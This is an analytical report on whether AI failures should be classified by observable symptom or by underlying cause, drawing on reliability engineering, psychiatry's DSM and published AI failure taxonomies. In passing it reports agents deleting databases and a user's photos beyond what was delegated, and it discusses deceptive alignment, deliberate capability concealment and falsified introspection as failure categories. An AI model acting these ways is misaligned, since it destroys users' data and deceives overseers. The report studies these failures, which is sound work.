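# Classifying AI System Failures by Observable Symptom or by Underlying Cause

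## What a failure is, and what counts as its symptom and its cause

A classification can group AI failures by symptom or by cause. A symptom is whatever an observer can record about a failure without knowing why it happened. A cause is a condition without which, other things equal, the failure would not have happened or would have been less likely. Medicine, safety engineering and software maintenance faced this choice long before anyone kept lists of AI failures. The two groupings often differ, because one symptom can have many causes and one cause can produce many symptoms.

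Take an invented case. On 1 September a retailer cuts its return period from sixty days to thirty for everything bought from that day on. In October a customer asks the retailer's AI assistant how long she has to return a lamp she bought in September. The assistant answers that she has sixty days. At least four different causes could lie behind that answer:

- The document index is stale. Assistants of this kind usually search an index of company documents and pass the passages they find to the language model along with the question. The nightly job that rebuilds the index skipped the September policy page, so the model receives the August one. Someone has to fix the job and rebuild the index. The model needs no change.
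- The serving software lost a turn of the conversation. Both rules are in the index, since the sixty-day rule still holds for older purchases. The customer gave her purchase date in her first message, but the software that assembles the conversation for the model dropped that message, and the model applied the older rule. An engineer has to find the bug. Better documents would not help.
- The model holds a false belief in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned the sixty-day rule from old web pages and repeats it even with the new page in its input. Repair means further training or a direct edit of the weights, and then checks that nothing else has shifted. A retailer that rents the model from another company can probably do neither, and has to work around the problem.
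- The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model, presses for an answer. The search finds only an archived page with a warning that it may be out of date. The prompt tells the model always to give a definite answer and never to send customers to staff, so the model gives the archived figure and leaves out the warning. The operator can rewrite that instruction in minutes, though testing the new wording takes longer.

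The customer sees the same sentence in every case, and an engineer who chooses the wrong fix will see that sentence again. The last case also has two causes, because either an up-to-date page or a less strict instruction would probably have prevented the answer.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) classify the case mainly as a failure of technical components, a level that includes the model, the data pipeline, retrieval and the serving infrastructure. They may well be right, but their brief account of the case would fit any of the four causes above, including a badly worded system prompt.

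Index problems are common. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components. They attributed 10.7% to index drift, in which a model update or data refresh leaves the index out of sync. The stale policy page is a similar problem, but not quite the same. In one of their cases, a scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers for comparison, but left the queries on the old one. The assistant wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis, so their 10.7% is a share of explained failures. They also cite an analysis by Yu and colleagues of 705 user-reported failures of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, which traced 45.7% to the environment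 and infrastructure, as with the lost turn, rather than to defects in the model.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three main terms, meant to apply to everything from single logic gates to computer networks with human operators. A failure is an event that occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

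The stale index shows how a fault, an error and a failure connect. Suppose the rebuild job has a bug that makes it skip any file with a space in its name. That bug is the fault, and it lies dormant until a clerk saves the new policy as "Returns September". The bug then becomes active and produces an error: the index still holds the August page as if it were current. When the customer asks her question, the error spreads into the model's input, and it becomes a failure only when the answer reaches her screen. Many errors never become failures. If the search had also found an announcement of the new rule, and the model had used it, she would have received a correct answer despite the fault.

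Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by its written specification. An assistant specified to "answer from the indexed documents" did exactly that for the lamp and still failed. In their terms, the specification had a fault. They accept that some failures are therefore open to dispute and take judgement to identify. This matters more for AI systems than for most of the machines they had in mind, since few operators could write down in advance what counts as a correct answer to an open question.

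The word "hypothesized" also matters, because it means a fault may be only what investigators suppose caused an error. The fault field in an incident record therefore holds a judgement, and sometimes a guess. The symptom entry can also be wrong, but a second person can usually check it against the transcript.

In the same paper, Avižienis and colleagues note that independent faults usually produce distinct errors but sometimes produce similar ones, where "similar" means that the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell the errors apart. Whether two failures look alike therefore depends on the instruments used to observe them. The customer has only the words "sixty days". An engineer with a log of everything the model received could learn much more: the August page with no warning on it points to the index, a missing first message points to the serving software, and a current page that the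 answer contradicts points to the weights. These are more detailed than what the customer can see, but they are still symptoms, because the engineer can record each of them before knowing why it happened.

Their term "silent failure" can mislead a modern reader, because they use it for a system that delivers nothing at all. In current writing on AI, the phrase usually means a failure that leaves the standard monitoring signals normal, as the lamp answer would. The older name for a failure that comes without a warning is "unsignaled failure".

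### Failure modes, effects and levels

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts record possible causes and symptoms in separate columns before anything has gone wrong. The US military first formalised the method in 1949 and revised it in 1980, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. Analysts ask how each part of a design could fail, why, and what would follow. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* describes this as working bottom-up, from the component to the whole system.

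The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as the way a failure is observed. A failure cause is the process or defect that is the basic reason for the failure, or that starts the deterioration leading to it. A failure effect is the consequence of the mode, and analysts record it for the item itself, the next level up, and the whole system.

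Here is the stale index on three levels, with the effect one level up in the last column:

| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Effect one level up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part: the document index | Returns the August policy page | The rebuild job skipped a file | The assistant tells the customer sixty days |
| Subsystem: the assistant | Tells the customer sixty days | The index returns the August policy page | The returns service refuses a return that the retailer had promised to accept |
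| Whole system: the returns service | Refuses a return that the retailer had promised to accept | The assistant tells the customer sixty days | The customer loses the price of the lamp |

Each effect reappears as the failure mode of the row below it, and each failure mode reappears there as the cause. The chain described by Avižienis and colleagues has the same step, since the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. The trade publication I-Connect007 equates the failure mode with the symptom, as distinct from the cause, but this holds only within one level. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* notes that "one person's symptom is another person's cause." For example, slow database reads are a symptom for the engineer who looks after the database and a cause for the engineer who looks after the slow website.

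So a classification by symptom has to specify where someone observes the failure. For an AI assistant, the natural place is outside the whole product, where users and operators encounter it. A team that maintains only the index will reasonably choose a different place, but then its counts cannot be added to the product team's.

The 1980 procedures exclude software, but NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's draft *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* includes it. The draft also adds the term failure mechanism, meaning the actual process that leads to a failure mode. Its examples include a capacitor that shorts after a voltage surge, software that cannot handle its input values, and a person who misreads an ambiguous instruction. More generally, a mechanism is the chain of steps that leads from a cause to a symptom. In the lamp example, the chain runs from the space in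 the file name, through the skipped page and the old text in the model's input, to the answer. People can know a cause without knowing the mechanism. If wrong answers begin with a software update and stop when the operator reverses it, the update was a cause, even if nobody yet knows how it produced them.

The Goddard draft also states two working assumptions of the method, that all inputs to the item are within specification and that failure modes occur one at a time. Neither fits a chat assistant well. Customers can type anything, and in the fourth version of the lamp case the archived page and the pushy instruction caused harm only in combination.

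### What an AI failure table puts in its columns

Pan and colleagues' FMEA for AI systems has a row that resembles the lamp example. It covers an AI agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next. The failure mode is memory poisoning or "zombie memory". Its typical causes are a passive store, no decay of old entries and no way to resolve conflicts between them. The detection signals are reuse of stale information and recurring unsupported assertions. The controls include filtering what enters the store, letting entries decay and recording deletions. If an assistant noted "returns: sixty days" in August and still relied on that note in October, it would reach the same wrong answer by a fifth route.

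The row is practical, but its columns do not match the 1980 definitions. "Poisoning" already describes how the bad entry got there, which is part of the cause, and what an observer would see is listed under detection signals. The table also has no column for effects, so a reader has to work out how the failure affects the customer.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example that includes an effect. The component is an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human ratings. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment occurs", in which a model only appears to have the aims its trainers want. The cause is a training process that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful, unprompted action. The paper rates the likelihood of detecting this failure mode as extremely low, by definition. But a failure mode that nobody can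 observe is hard to reconcile with a definition based on how people observe a failure. It looks more like a hypothesized fault in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues.

Categories presented as causes can also describe symptoms, and some lists mix the two. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts the mistakes of AI judges into seven "root-cause" categories but defines them by observable behaviours. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups agent failures by where in a run they show up (reasoning, control flow or action), but its list includes both symptoms and causes. "Execution failure" is a runtime error that anyone can read in a log, while "insufficient context" means that essential information is missing from the model's input, which then causes a reasoning error. The lost conversation turn would fall under "insufficient context", a label that already explains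 the wrong answer.

A column heading is therefore weak evidence of what the column holds. A better test is whether someone who did not know why the failure happened could fill in the column. If so, the column records a symptom.

### Harm and severity

Harm is the damage a failure does to people, organisations, property or the environment, and severity is how bad that damage is. Neither follows from the symptom or the cause. The same fault can give the same wrong answer about returns to a visitor who buys nothing, which harms nobody, or to a thousand customers who rely on it, which creates a serious problem for the retailer.

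The engineering standards keep these things separate. Avižienis and colleagues allow one failure mode to have several severities. The Department of Defense grades severity by the worst consequence a failure could have. In the NASA Goddard Space Flight Center draft, analysts score how often a failure mode will occur *due to a certain cause*, how severe its effect is, and how well the design mitigates the failure or a process detects it. They then multiply the three scores. The product is used to set priorities, but it is useless for grouping failures because a frequent nuisance (10 × 2 × 5) and a rare disaster (2 × 10 × 5) both score 100.

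Lists of AI failures often include harm as a category alongside other kinds of category. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts incidents into six classes, and in two of its incidents a model invented legal advice or citations. Both incidents fit the hallucination class by mechanism and the legal liability class by consequence. If a scheme allows only one label per incident, the coder has to leave out one of these facts. An independent annotator still matched the author's label on all twenty incidents in a sample, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 1. Kappa measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would give, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Two people can therefore apply a scheme in the same way even when it defines some classes by mechanism and others by consequence.

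In this report, an "incident" is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Legal definitions are narrower. Many failures are not incidents, so a database of incidents is a poor sample of failures.

### Syndromes, and the uses of a grouping

Failures can also be classified by syndrome, which falls between a single symptom and a known cause. In medicine, a syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, whether or not anyone knows their cause. Suppose one batch of the retailer's wrong answers began in the first week of September, concerns only policies that changed that week, and is the same for every customer. Suppose another batch occurs only in long conversations, on any subject, and disappears when the customer starts a new conversation. These are probably two problems, and we can see that before anyone finds the stale index or the dropped message.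 Classifying the failures only by the symptom "the assistant gave a wrong policy" would put both problems in the same category.

How good any such grouping is depends on its use, and there are three main uses. Detection means noticing that a failure is under way, so a group must be recognizable from something a person or a monitor can observe. Reporting means counting failures and telling others about them, which the law requires in some places. It works only if two people with the same facts put a case in the same group. Mitigation covers containment, which stops or limits harm without removing the cause, and repair, which removes or disables the cause. The cases in a group should therefore respond to the same action.

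A group named "outdated policy given as current" would work fairly well for detection, since anyone with the current policy can recognize a case. It would work for reporting if coders had the policy and its dates. It would be close to useless for repair, because the four causes need different fixes and the name doesn't show which team should handle a case. Containment is easier because the retailer can immediately switch off answers about returns, which protects customers whichever of the four causes is responsible.

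## Grouping failures by observable symptom

Two coders can disagree about which answers belong in a group named "outdated policy given as current." For example, they may disagree about whether to count an answer that came with a warning. To make the group usable, someone has to decide in advance what receives a label and what a coder must check before assigning it.

### Writing the criteria

A unit is the thing being labeled, and work on AI failures mostly uses four. An output is a single answer or action. A run is all the steps in an agent's attempt at a task. An interaction is everything that passes between a system and the people who deal with it. An incident is the largest unit and can include many interactions.

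The choice of unit changes the count. Suppose the customer with the lamp asks three times in one conversation and gets the answer "sixty days" each time. Another 400 customers get the same answer once each, and then a newspaper reports the error. That makes 403 outputs, 401 interactions and one incident, and a list that records only the incident can't be used to recover the other counts. It is therefore usually safest to record a failure at the smallest unit in which it is visible, and to note the run, interaction and incident it belongs to. That unit is the output for a wrong answer and the run for an agent that repeats the same step for an hour.

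The unit also decides what the groups are about. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes. They chose to classify what happened between an agent and the people around it, rather than what the system produced or what harm followed. The effect is easiest to see in four cases where an agent deleted data:

- Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze. This is an example of "insufficient control".
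- A Cursor agent deleted another company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, an example of "no timely intervention".
- Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive partition while clearing a cache, and recovery largely failed. They use it to illustrate "no effective repair".
- Claude Cowork removed a folder of family photographs while tidying a desktop, and the user could not see which files were going. That illustrates "limited visibility".

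Someone classifying outputs would probably put all four cases under "deleted data it should have kept". Wang and colleagues want to know which controls users lack, so they separate the cases by what a user could still see, stop or undo. Their modes would be less convenient for an engineer trying to find every unsafe delete command.

They also require that the failures come from deployed agents and be documented as they occurred, not drawn from threat models or staged tests. Each mode is based on what the source reports show rather than on inferred intentions or mental states. This is a good rule for any symptom criterion, because an outsider with the right documents should be able to check whether the criterion is met.

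For the retailer, an answer might belong in the group if all of the following hold:

- It states a policy term as one that applies to this customer now.
- The version of the policy that covers her purchase gives a different term.
- An earlier version of the policy gives the term she heard.
- Nothing in the answer warns that the term may be out of date.

A coder needs the transcript, the purchase date and dated copies of the policy. The lamp answer qualifies whichever of its four causes produced it. Verbs need care because some of them assume a cause. A coder can check whether "the answer contradicts the customer's first message", but "the assistant forgot the first message" is a theory, and it is false if the serving software dropped the message before the model received it. "Ignored" and "hid" also assume a cause.

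Criteria also need thresholds. For an error such as "31 days" instead of 30, a sensible rule is to count it if a customer who relied on it could lose money or a right. For repetition, the threshold might be three identical steps with identical results. A lower threshold catches more real failures but also more harmless oddities, so the right number depends on how much time people have to review false alarms.

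Exclusions remove cases that meet the criteria but do not belong in the group. If the customer asked what the rule had been in August, "sixty days" was correct. If she gave the wrong purchase date, the assistant may have answered properly on the facts it had. A coder must be able to check an exclusion as easily as a criterion. Nobody can apply "Exclude answers caused by a software bug" until someone has found the cause, and applying it would mean the group was no longer defined by symptom alone.

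A classification scheme also has to set how many labels each case can have. Wang and colleagues let coders assign every failure mode that the reports supported, which produced 1,142 labels for 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each. Using a single label makes the percentages simpler but loses information, as with the invented legal citations. With several labels per case, the percentages add up to more than 100, so any table has to state whether it counts labels or cases.

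The first set of categories will need revision once it is tested on cases. Two of the researchers began by describing 200 randomly chosen incidents in their own words and grouping the descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They split a group when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged groups that described the same breakdown from different positions. For instance, they put cases where users could not tell what an agent had access to under "boundary violation", because in both the agent went beyond what users thought they had delegated. It helps to record such reasons so that the next person doesn't have to repeat the argument.

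Finally, a scheme needs an "other" category, and someone has to read the cases in it. Without that category, coders put odd cases in the nearest group, and the record doesn't show that they fit poorly. A large "other" category suggests that the named categories need revision. Under the psychiatric diagnostic manual used until 2013, the most common eating disorder diagnosis in many clinics was "not otherwise specified", because many patients didn't meet the criteria for a named disorder. The next edition loosened the criteria for anorexia and bulimia and made binge eating a separate category.

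Wang and colleagues list no residual mode, but they made a comparable check. They sampled 280 records that their search had passed over, found 23 that belonged in the study, and could code all 23 with the existing modes. This result is only partly reassuring, because few cases will fit no mode when one is as broad as "boundary violation", which covers 261 of the 695 incidents.

### DSM-III and its critics

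The best-known switch from classifying by cause to classifying by symptom took place in American psychiatry. American clinicians diagnose disorders using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association (APA). The second edition, from 1968, described each disorder in a short prose passage, and some passages relied on psychoanalytic theory. According to its account of the neuroses, patients might unconsciously control their anxiety through mechanisms such as displacement. Psychiatrists could not observe these mechanisms even if they accepted the theory, and those who rejected it had little else on which to base a diagnosis.

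Psychiatrists often disagreed on diagnoses. When American and British psychiatrists watched the same filmed interviews around 1970, the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia far more often. In 1974, Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reviewed the published studies of diagnostic agreement and found it satisfactory for only three broad categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism.

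Spitzer then led the third edition, DSM-III, published in 1980. It replaced the prose with lists of criteria and, for most disorders, left out any claim about cause. For a major depressive episode, a patient needed low mood or a loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms, nearly every day for two weeks. The clinician then had to rule out several alternatives, including ordinary grief. Spitzer and his colleagues accepted that mental disorders had causes, but they argued that clinicians from rival schools could agree on a patient's symptoms while disagreeing about what caused them. Where they thought a cause was clear, they kept it, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, which was new in that edition and requires a traumatic event.

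With shared symptom criteria, researchers in different cities could recruit patients by the same rules and compare their results, and a psychoanalyst and a pharmacologist could fill in the same form. Diagnostic agreement improved, but unevenly, and the field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition, later found weak agreement on some common diagnoses.

Critics replied that agreement does not make a category correct. Astrologers, for example, agree on who is a Leo. The complaint has lasted, and Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible* reports that experts have called the manual's way of classifying mental illness scientifically invalid. The depression criteria show one reason for doubt. Four of the eight listed symptoms were enough, so two patients could receive the same diagnosis without sharing any symptom on the list, and it would be surprising if every such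 pair had the same thing wrong with them.

The manual was also less neutral than it looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) notes that the DSM-5 definition of a mental disorder has two parts, a syndrome that a clinician can observe and an underlying dysfunction that the syndrome reflects. The second part is a claim about causes, although it doesn't specify the particular cause. The entry also notes that a trait that counts as a symptom in one setting may be normal or even admired in another. Similarly, a court case invented by an AI system is a failure in a legal brief but acceptable in a novel.

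Grief caused the most trouble. A recently widowed man and a man with depression can have the same symptoms for the same number of weeks, and the early criteria separated them by the cause of their sadness. When the APA proposed to drop this exclusion for grief in DSM-5, critics accused it of turning normal feelings into an illness, but the APA dropped it anyway. Keeping the exclusion makes a symptom category depend on a judgement about cause, while dropping it brings in people whom many would not call ill. Anyone who wants to exclude "reasonable" mistakes from a list of AI failures faces the same choice.

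The American Psychiatric Association (APA) now wants to bring causes back into the DSM. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026) reports that a committee the APA's board set up in 2024 has proposed a four-part assessment. A clinician would record the patient's circumstances and daily functioning; biomarkers and other biological factors; a diagnosis, which can be broad or specific; and symptoms that occur across many conditions. The committee would also change "Statistical" in the DSM's title to "Scientific". In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo (2026), who chairs the committee, says it is considering a move away from "theoretical agnosticism" and towards treating biology and environment as key determinants of mental disorders.

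Biological markers are not ready for use in psychiatric diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) lists candidates such as polygenic risk scores, which add up many small genetic effects, and subtypes of depression defined by inflammation or brain imaging. Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* reports the APA's own caveat that such markers lack validation for routine use. A former committee member who worked on the biological proposals writes in Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* that researchers' understanding of the biology is still evolving slowly.

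The four-part proposal is worth copying for its layout, which gives biology its own place beside the diagnosis, even though the biology subcommittee hopes the categories will eventually be based on biology. A clinician without a blood test or scan could still record a broad diagnosis. An AI team with a transcript but no logs is in much the same position.

### MAST and the failures of agent teams

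The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures in teams of language-model agents working on a shared task. Cemri and colleagues studied seven frameworks for building such teams on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and identified 14 failure modes in three categories: specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The annotators labelled whole runs, reading the full trace of what the agents wrote and did. The team refined the modes through repeated studies of annotator agreement, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and built a language-model judge to label runs at scale.

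Many of the modes are close to pure observation. "Step repetition" needs only a trace that shows the same step again, and "premature termination" needs a trace and a statement of what counts as finished. "Loss of conversation history" also implies a cause, that the earlier text had gone missing. A coder sees only that an agent contradicts an earlier message or asks for something it already had, and a model can also contradict text that is still in its input.

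MAST's three top-level categories also imply causes. Cemri and colleagues put "disobey task specification" under specification issues. A coder can check the disobedience by comparing the instruction with the result, but the category places the fault in the specification. If the instruction was clear and the model did not follow it, an engineer who relies on the category will look in the wrong place. Anyone using MAST to count symptoms would do better to keep the 14 modes and treat the three categories as hypotheses about cause.

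Other researchers have since applied the modes to their own systems, and this has shown how well they travel. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used them on the runs of AI agents that carry out investigations. One mode, "incorrect verification", means that an agent approves an output that is wrong. It separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode, but it was common in both:

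| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

A run can contain a failure mode and still succeed, perhaps because a later step corrects the mistake. Counting every run with this mode as a failure would misclassify half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs. A record therefore needs separate fields for the failure mode of a step and the outcome of the whole run.

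*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to fit three failures of forecasting teams into MAST. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which the paper calls a clear communication breakdown. In another, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, a clear verification failure. In the third, the team drifted to a midpoint between its members' estimates, which did not match any single mode. The paper places this case closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as state desynchronisation. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, mode 2.4 is information withholding, so pooling the two papers' results by code number would combine different kinds of failure. The midpoint case would have been more useful in an "other" category.

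Even a category based on plain observation may apply only to a particular kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that act for different people or organisations and keep private records. Cemri and colleagues developed MAST from systems in which the agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. Three of its modes (step repetition, conversation reset and loss of conversation history) depend on that shared process and have no counterpart in the 2026 paper's taxonomy. Some failures among separate agents also have no MAST equivalent, such as a capability that one agent has and the others never discover. The MAST criteria were sound for the systems studied but needed a statement of which systems they covered.

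### Psychopathia Machinalis

Watson and Hessami (2025) explicitly model *Psychopathia Machinalis* on psychiatry. They describe 32 dysfunctions of AI systems on seven axes: epistemic, cognitive, alignment, ontological (disturbances in how a system represents itself), tool and interface, memetic (the spread of harmful patterns of information) and revaluation (changes to a system's basic values). Each entry has descriptive features, diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue and possible remedies. They drew on the research literature and on public reports of odd behaviour. They stress that the psychiatric language is an analogy, and they do not claim that machines suffer or are conscious.

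*Psychopathia Machinalis* describes its taxonomy as classifying failures by behaviour, unlike lists of attacks, which classify by cause. Yet it includes a dysfunction only if the dysfunction has a plausible and distinct cause. This requirement helped separate Parasymulaic Mimesis, in which a model has learned to imitate disordered patterns, from Personality Inversion, in which a contrary persona emerges. Two transcripts could therefore look the same but belong to different disorders.

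The entries vary a good deal in how much they assume, as do the modes of the other two taxonomies:

| Category | What a coder can check | What the name or description adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition (MAST) | The trace shows the same step again | Nothing |
| Loss of conversation history (MAST) | The agent contradicts or asks again for earlier information | The earlier text was missing from its input |
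| Cross-Session Context Shunting (Watson and Hessami) | One user sees another user's data | Very little |
| Synthetic Confabulation (Watson and Hessami) | A fluent statement has no basis in fact | The system made it up, rather than copying someone else's error |
| Falsified Introspection (Watson and Hessami) | The model's account of its reasoning conflicts with other evidence | The other evidence shows how it really reached the answer |
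| Covert Capability Concealment (Watson and Hessami) | The model fails a task that it passes elsewhere | It is hiding the ability on purpose |
| Unhealthy dependency (Wang and colleagues) | A person uses an agent heavily and withdraws from others | The use contributed to the withdrawal |

A category lower in the middle of this range can still be useful. Covert Capability Concealment, for example, may be real and important, but an outsider who sees a model fail a task it passed last week can record only the uneven performance. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model hid something.

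Watson and Hessami tested their categories on 12 colleagues who were familiar with AI. Each read 20 short descriptions of real cases and chose the best of three diagnoses. On average the raters matched the most common answer 83.8% of the time, and one pair of self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70. Watson and Hessami fairly present this as a small preliminary study. The 83.8% should be compared with a baseline of about 48%, the rate at which twelve people guessing at random among three options would match the most common answer. The baseline is that high because each rater's own vote helps determine the most common answer.

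The wording of the cases also made the task easier. One case describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that produced a faulty sorting routine, and adds that the bug "signaled internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals". One of the three options was a disorder whose short description begins with conflict between internal subagents. A coder who had seen only the routine would have known that it sorts 2-1-1 incorrectly but would have known nothing about subagents. Test cases for a symptom scheme should contain only the information an observer would have had at the time.

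Watson and Hessami define a synthetic pathology as a persistent pattern that goes beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. Yet their test cases include two software bugs: a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. These were included because their symptoms matched, as one would expect in a classification by symptom. Applying the exclusion for simple bugs requires knowing the cause, so it has the same defect as the grief exclusion.

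### For and against symptom groups

The case for grouping failures by symptom is mostly practical. A coder can assign a symptom group on the day of the failure, before anyone has read a log. People outside the company can do this too. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from public reports, and could hardly have sorted them by technical cause, because news stories rarely include one. People who disagree about why language models invent facts can still agree on how many invented facts a given model produced last month.

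Treating a symptom group as a single problem can mislead engineers. Suppose the retailer receives 100 complaints a week about outdated policies, 60 from the stale index and 40 from the pushy system prompt. Engineers repair the index and the complaints fall to 40. The repair has completely fixed one cause and had no effect on the other, but engineers who believe the group has one cause will conclude that it works in 60% of cases, and may spend another month improving it. Medical trials have the same problem when a diagnosis covers several conditions and a drug helps only one of them.

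Grouping by symptom can also separate failures that share a cause. The rebuild job that skips files with a space in their names could make the assistant quote an old return period to one customer and deny that a new product exists to another. A third customer might get two different answers in one conversation, if the search found an announcement of the new rule only the first time. These cases fall into three symptom groups, and each group may be too small to attract attention. Dates and software versions can help connect them, since a shared cause is a good first guess if all three groups grow in the week after the same change.

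A subtler mistake is to use the name of a group to explain its members. For example, when an assistant cites a court case that does not exist, someone might say it invented the citation because it hallucinates. If hallucinating means presenting invented things as fact, this explanation amounts to "it invented the citation because it invents things". Readers can catch this mistake by replacing the name with its definition and checking whether the explanation still adds information.

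A symptom label can sometimes help narrow down the cause of a failure. For example, "it hallucinated" can mean that a false citation appeared in none of the documents the model received, which an engineer can check in a log. This rules out the possibility that the model copied the citation from a bad web page, but leaves several other explanations, such as a prompt that demanded a source when the search had found none. The label cannot replace the available tests that divide hallucinations by cause. Grouping failures by symptom can also support a prediction without explaining the failures. If all the earlier cases in a group stopped when the customer opened a new conversation, the next one probably will too.

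*Psychopathia Machinalis* presents its categories as a language for describing symptoms, but such descriptions can easily be treated as explanations. Watson and Hessami suggest, for example, that Parasymulaic Mimesis "could be the underlying pathology" when an AI generates manipulative media. If the manipulative media is the only evidence for the disorder, the diagnosis explains nothing. But the underlying idea that the model learned the pattern from its training data is a causal hypothesis, which researchers could test by training a similar model without that data.

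When someone enters "hallucination" in a ticket's cause field and closes the ticket, they record the symptom as its own cause. The underlying fault, such as an index-rebuilding job that skips files with spaces in their names, remains unfixed.

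## Grouping failures by underlying cause

An engineer who doesn't accept "hallucination" as the cause of the lamp answer can find several other facts to put in the cause field. The model's input contained the August page because the nightly job skips file names with spaces. The programmer who wrote the job never tested it on such a name, and the job raises no alarm when it skips a file. The retailer had also moved the person who used to check the index to another team.

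Anyone who groups failures by cause has to decide how far back to trace each failure, where one category ends and the next begins, how many causes a failure may have, and what evidence to require before assigning a cause. Two careful people who make these decisions differently will sort the same failures into different groups, even if they agree on all the facts.

### How far back to trace

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) used a house fire to explain what people mean when they pick out a cause. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused the fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together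 were sufficient to start the fire, although other sets would also have been sufficient. Mackie called this an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient".

In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for whatever else A needed, and Y for all the other ways P could come about. In one version of the lamp case, the system prompt requires a definite answer and the search finds only an archived page. We could let A be the instruction and put the archived page in X, or the reverse, because nothing in the logic makes one of them the cause and the other a mere circumstance.

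The cause people name usually depends on the question they are asking. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the range of cases within which a person is looking for a difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other people exposed to the same radiation did not, radiation can't be the answer, because they all had it. The clerk and the programmer at the retailer could disagree in the same way without either having a fact wrong. The programmer blames the file name because, of all the files the job has handled, it skipped the one with a space in its name. The clerk blames the job because most other jobs would have handled that file.

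Published accounts of real failures differ in this way too. For example, three accounts of the Air Canada chatbot case give different explanations, all of which could be right. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to technical components. *Evaluation Blindness* attributes it to the lack of any component that checked the chatbot's claims against the live policy. The tribunal that decided the case held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

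In root cause analysis, investigators keep asking why until they reach something they regard as fundamental. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed in 1990 that they tend to stop when the information runs out, or when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event or something they know how to cure. Peerally, Carr and colleagues think the method has value, but argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017) that hospitals adopted it from other industries without adapting it enough. They list eight problems, including the search for a single root cause, the influence of internal politics on the findings, and weak remedies. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds that there is little data showing the method works, although it is one of the most widely used approaches to improving patient safety.

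Investigators also tend to find what their method leads them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that each was based on a particular kind of accident model. They argued that investigators find causes that reflect such assumptions, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix. If the retailer's incident form offers "data", "model" and "prompt" as causes, its staff will find faults in those three, and the counts will leave out the decision to move the person who checked the index.

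Defenders of causal classification can accept most of this and reply that the causes worth naming are those somebody can change. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave the example of a car that overturns on a bend. The driver says the cause was taking the bend too fast, the road surveyor says it was the camber, and the manufacturer says it was the car's high centre of gravity. Each names the condition he could have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories built on this idea, in which a cause is something that can be manipulated to change its effect. Philosophers have objected that these theories are circular, because manipulating something already means causing a change in it. They have also objected that the theories depend too much on human abilities, since the moon causes the tides although nobody can move it.

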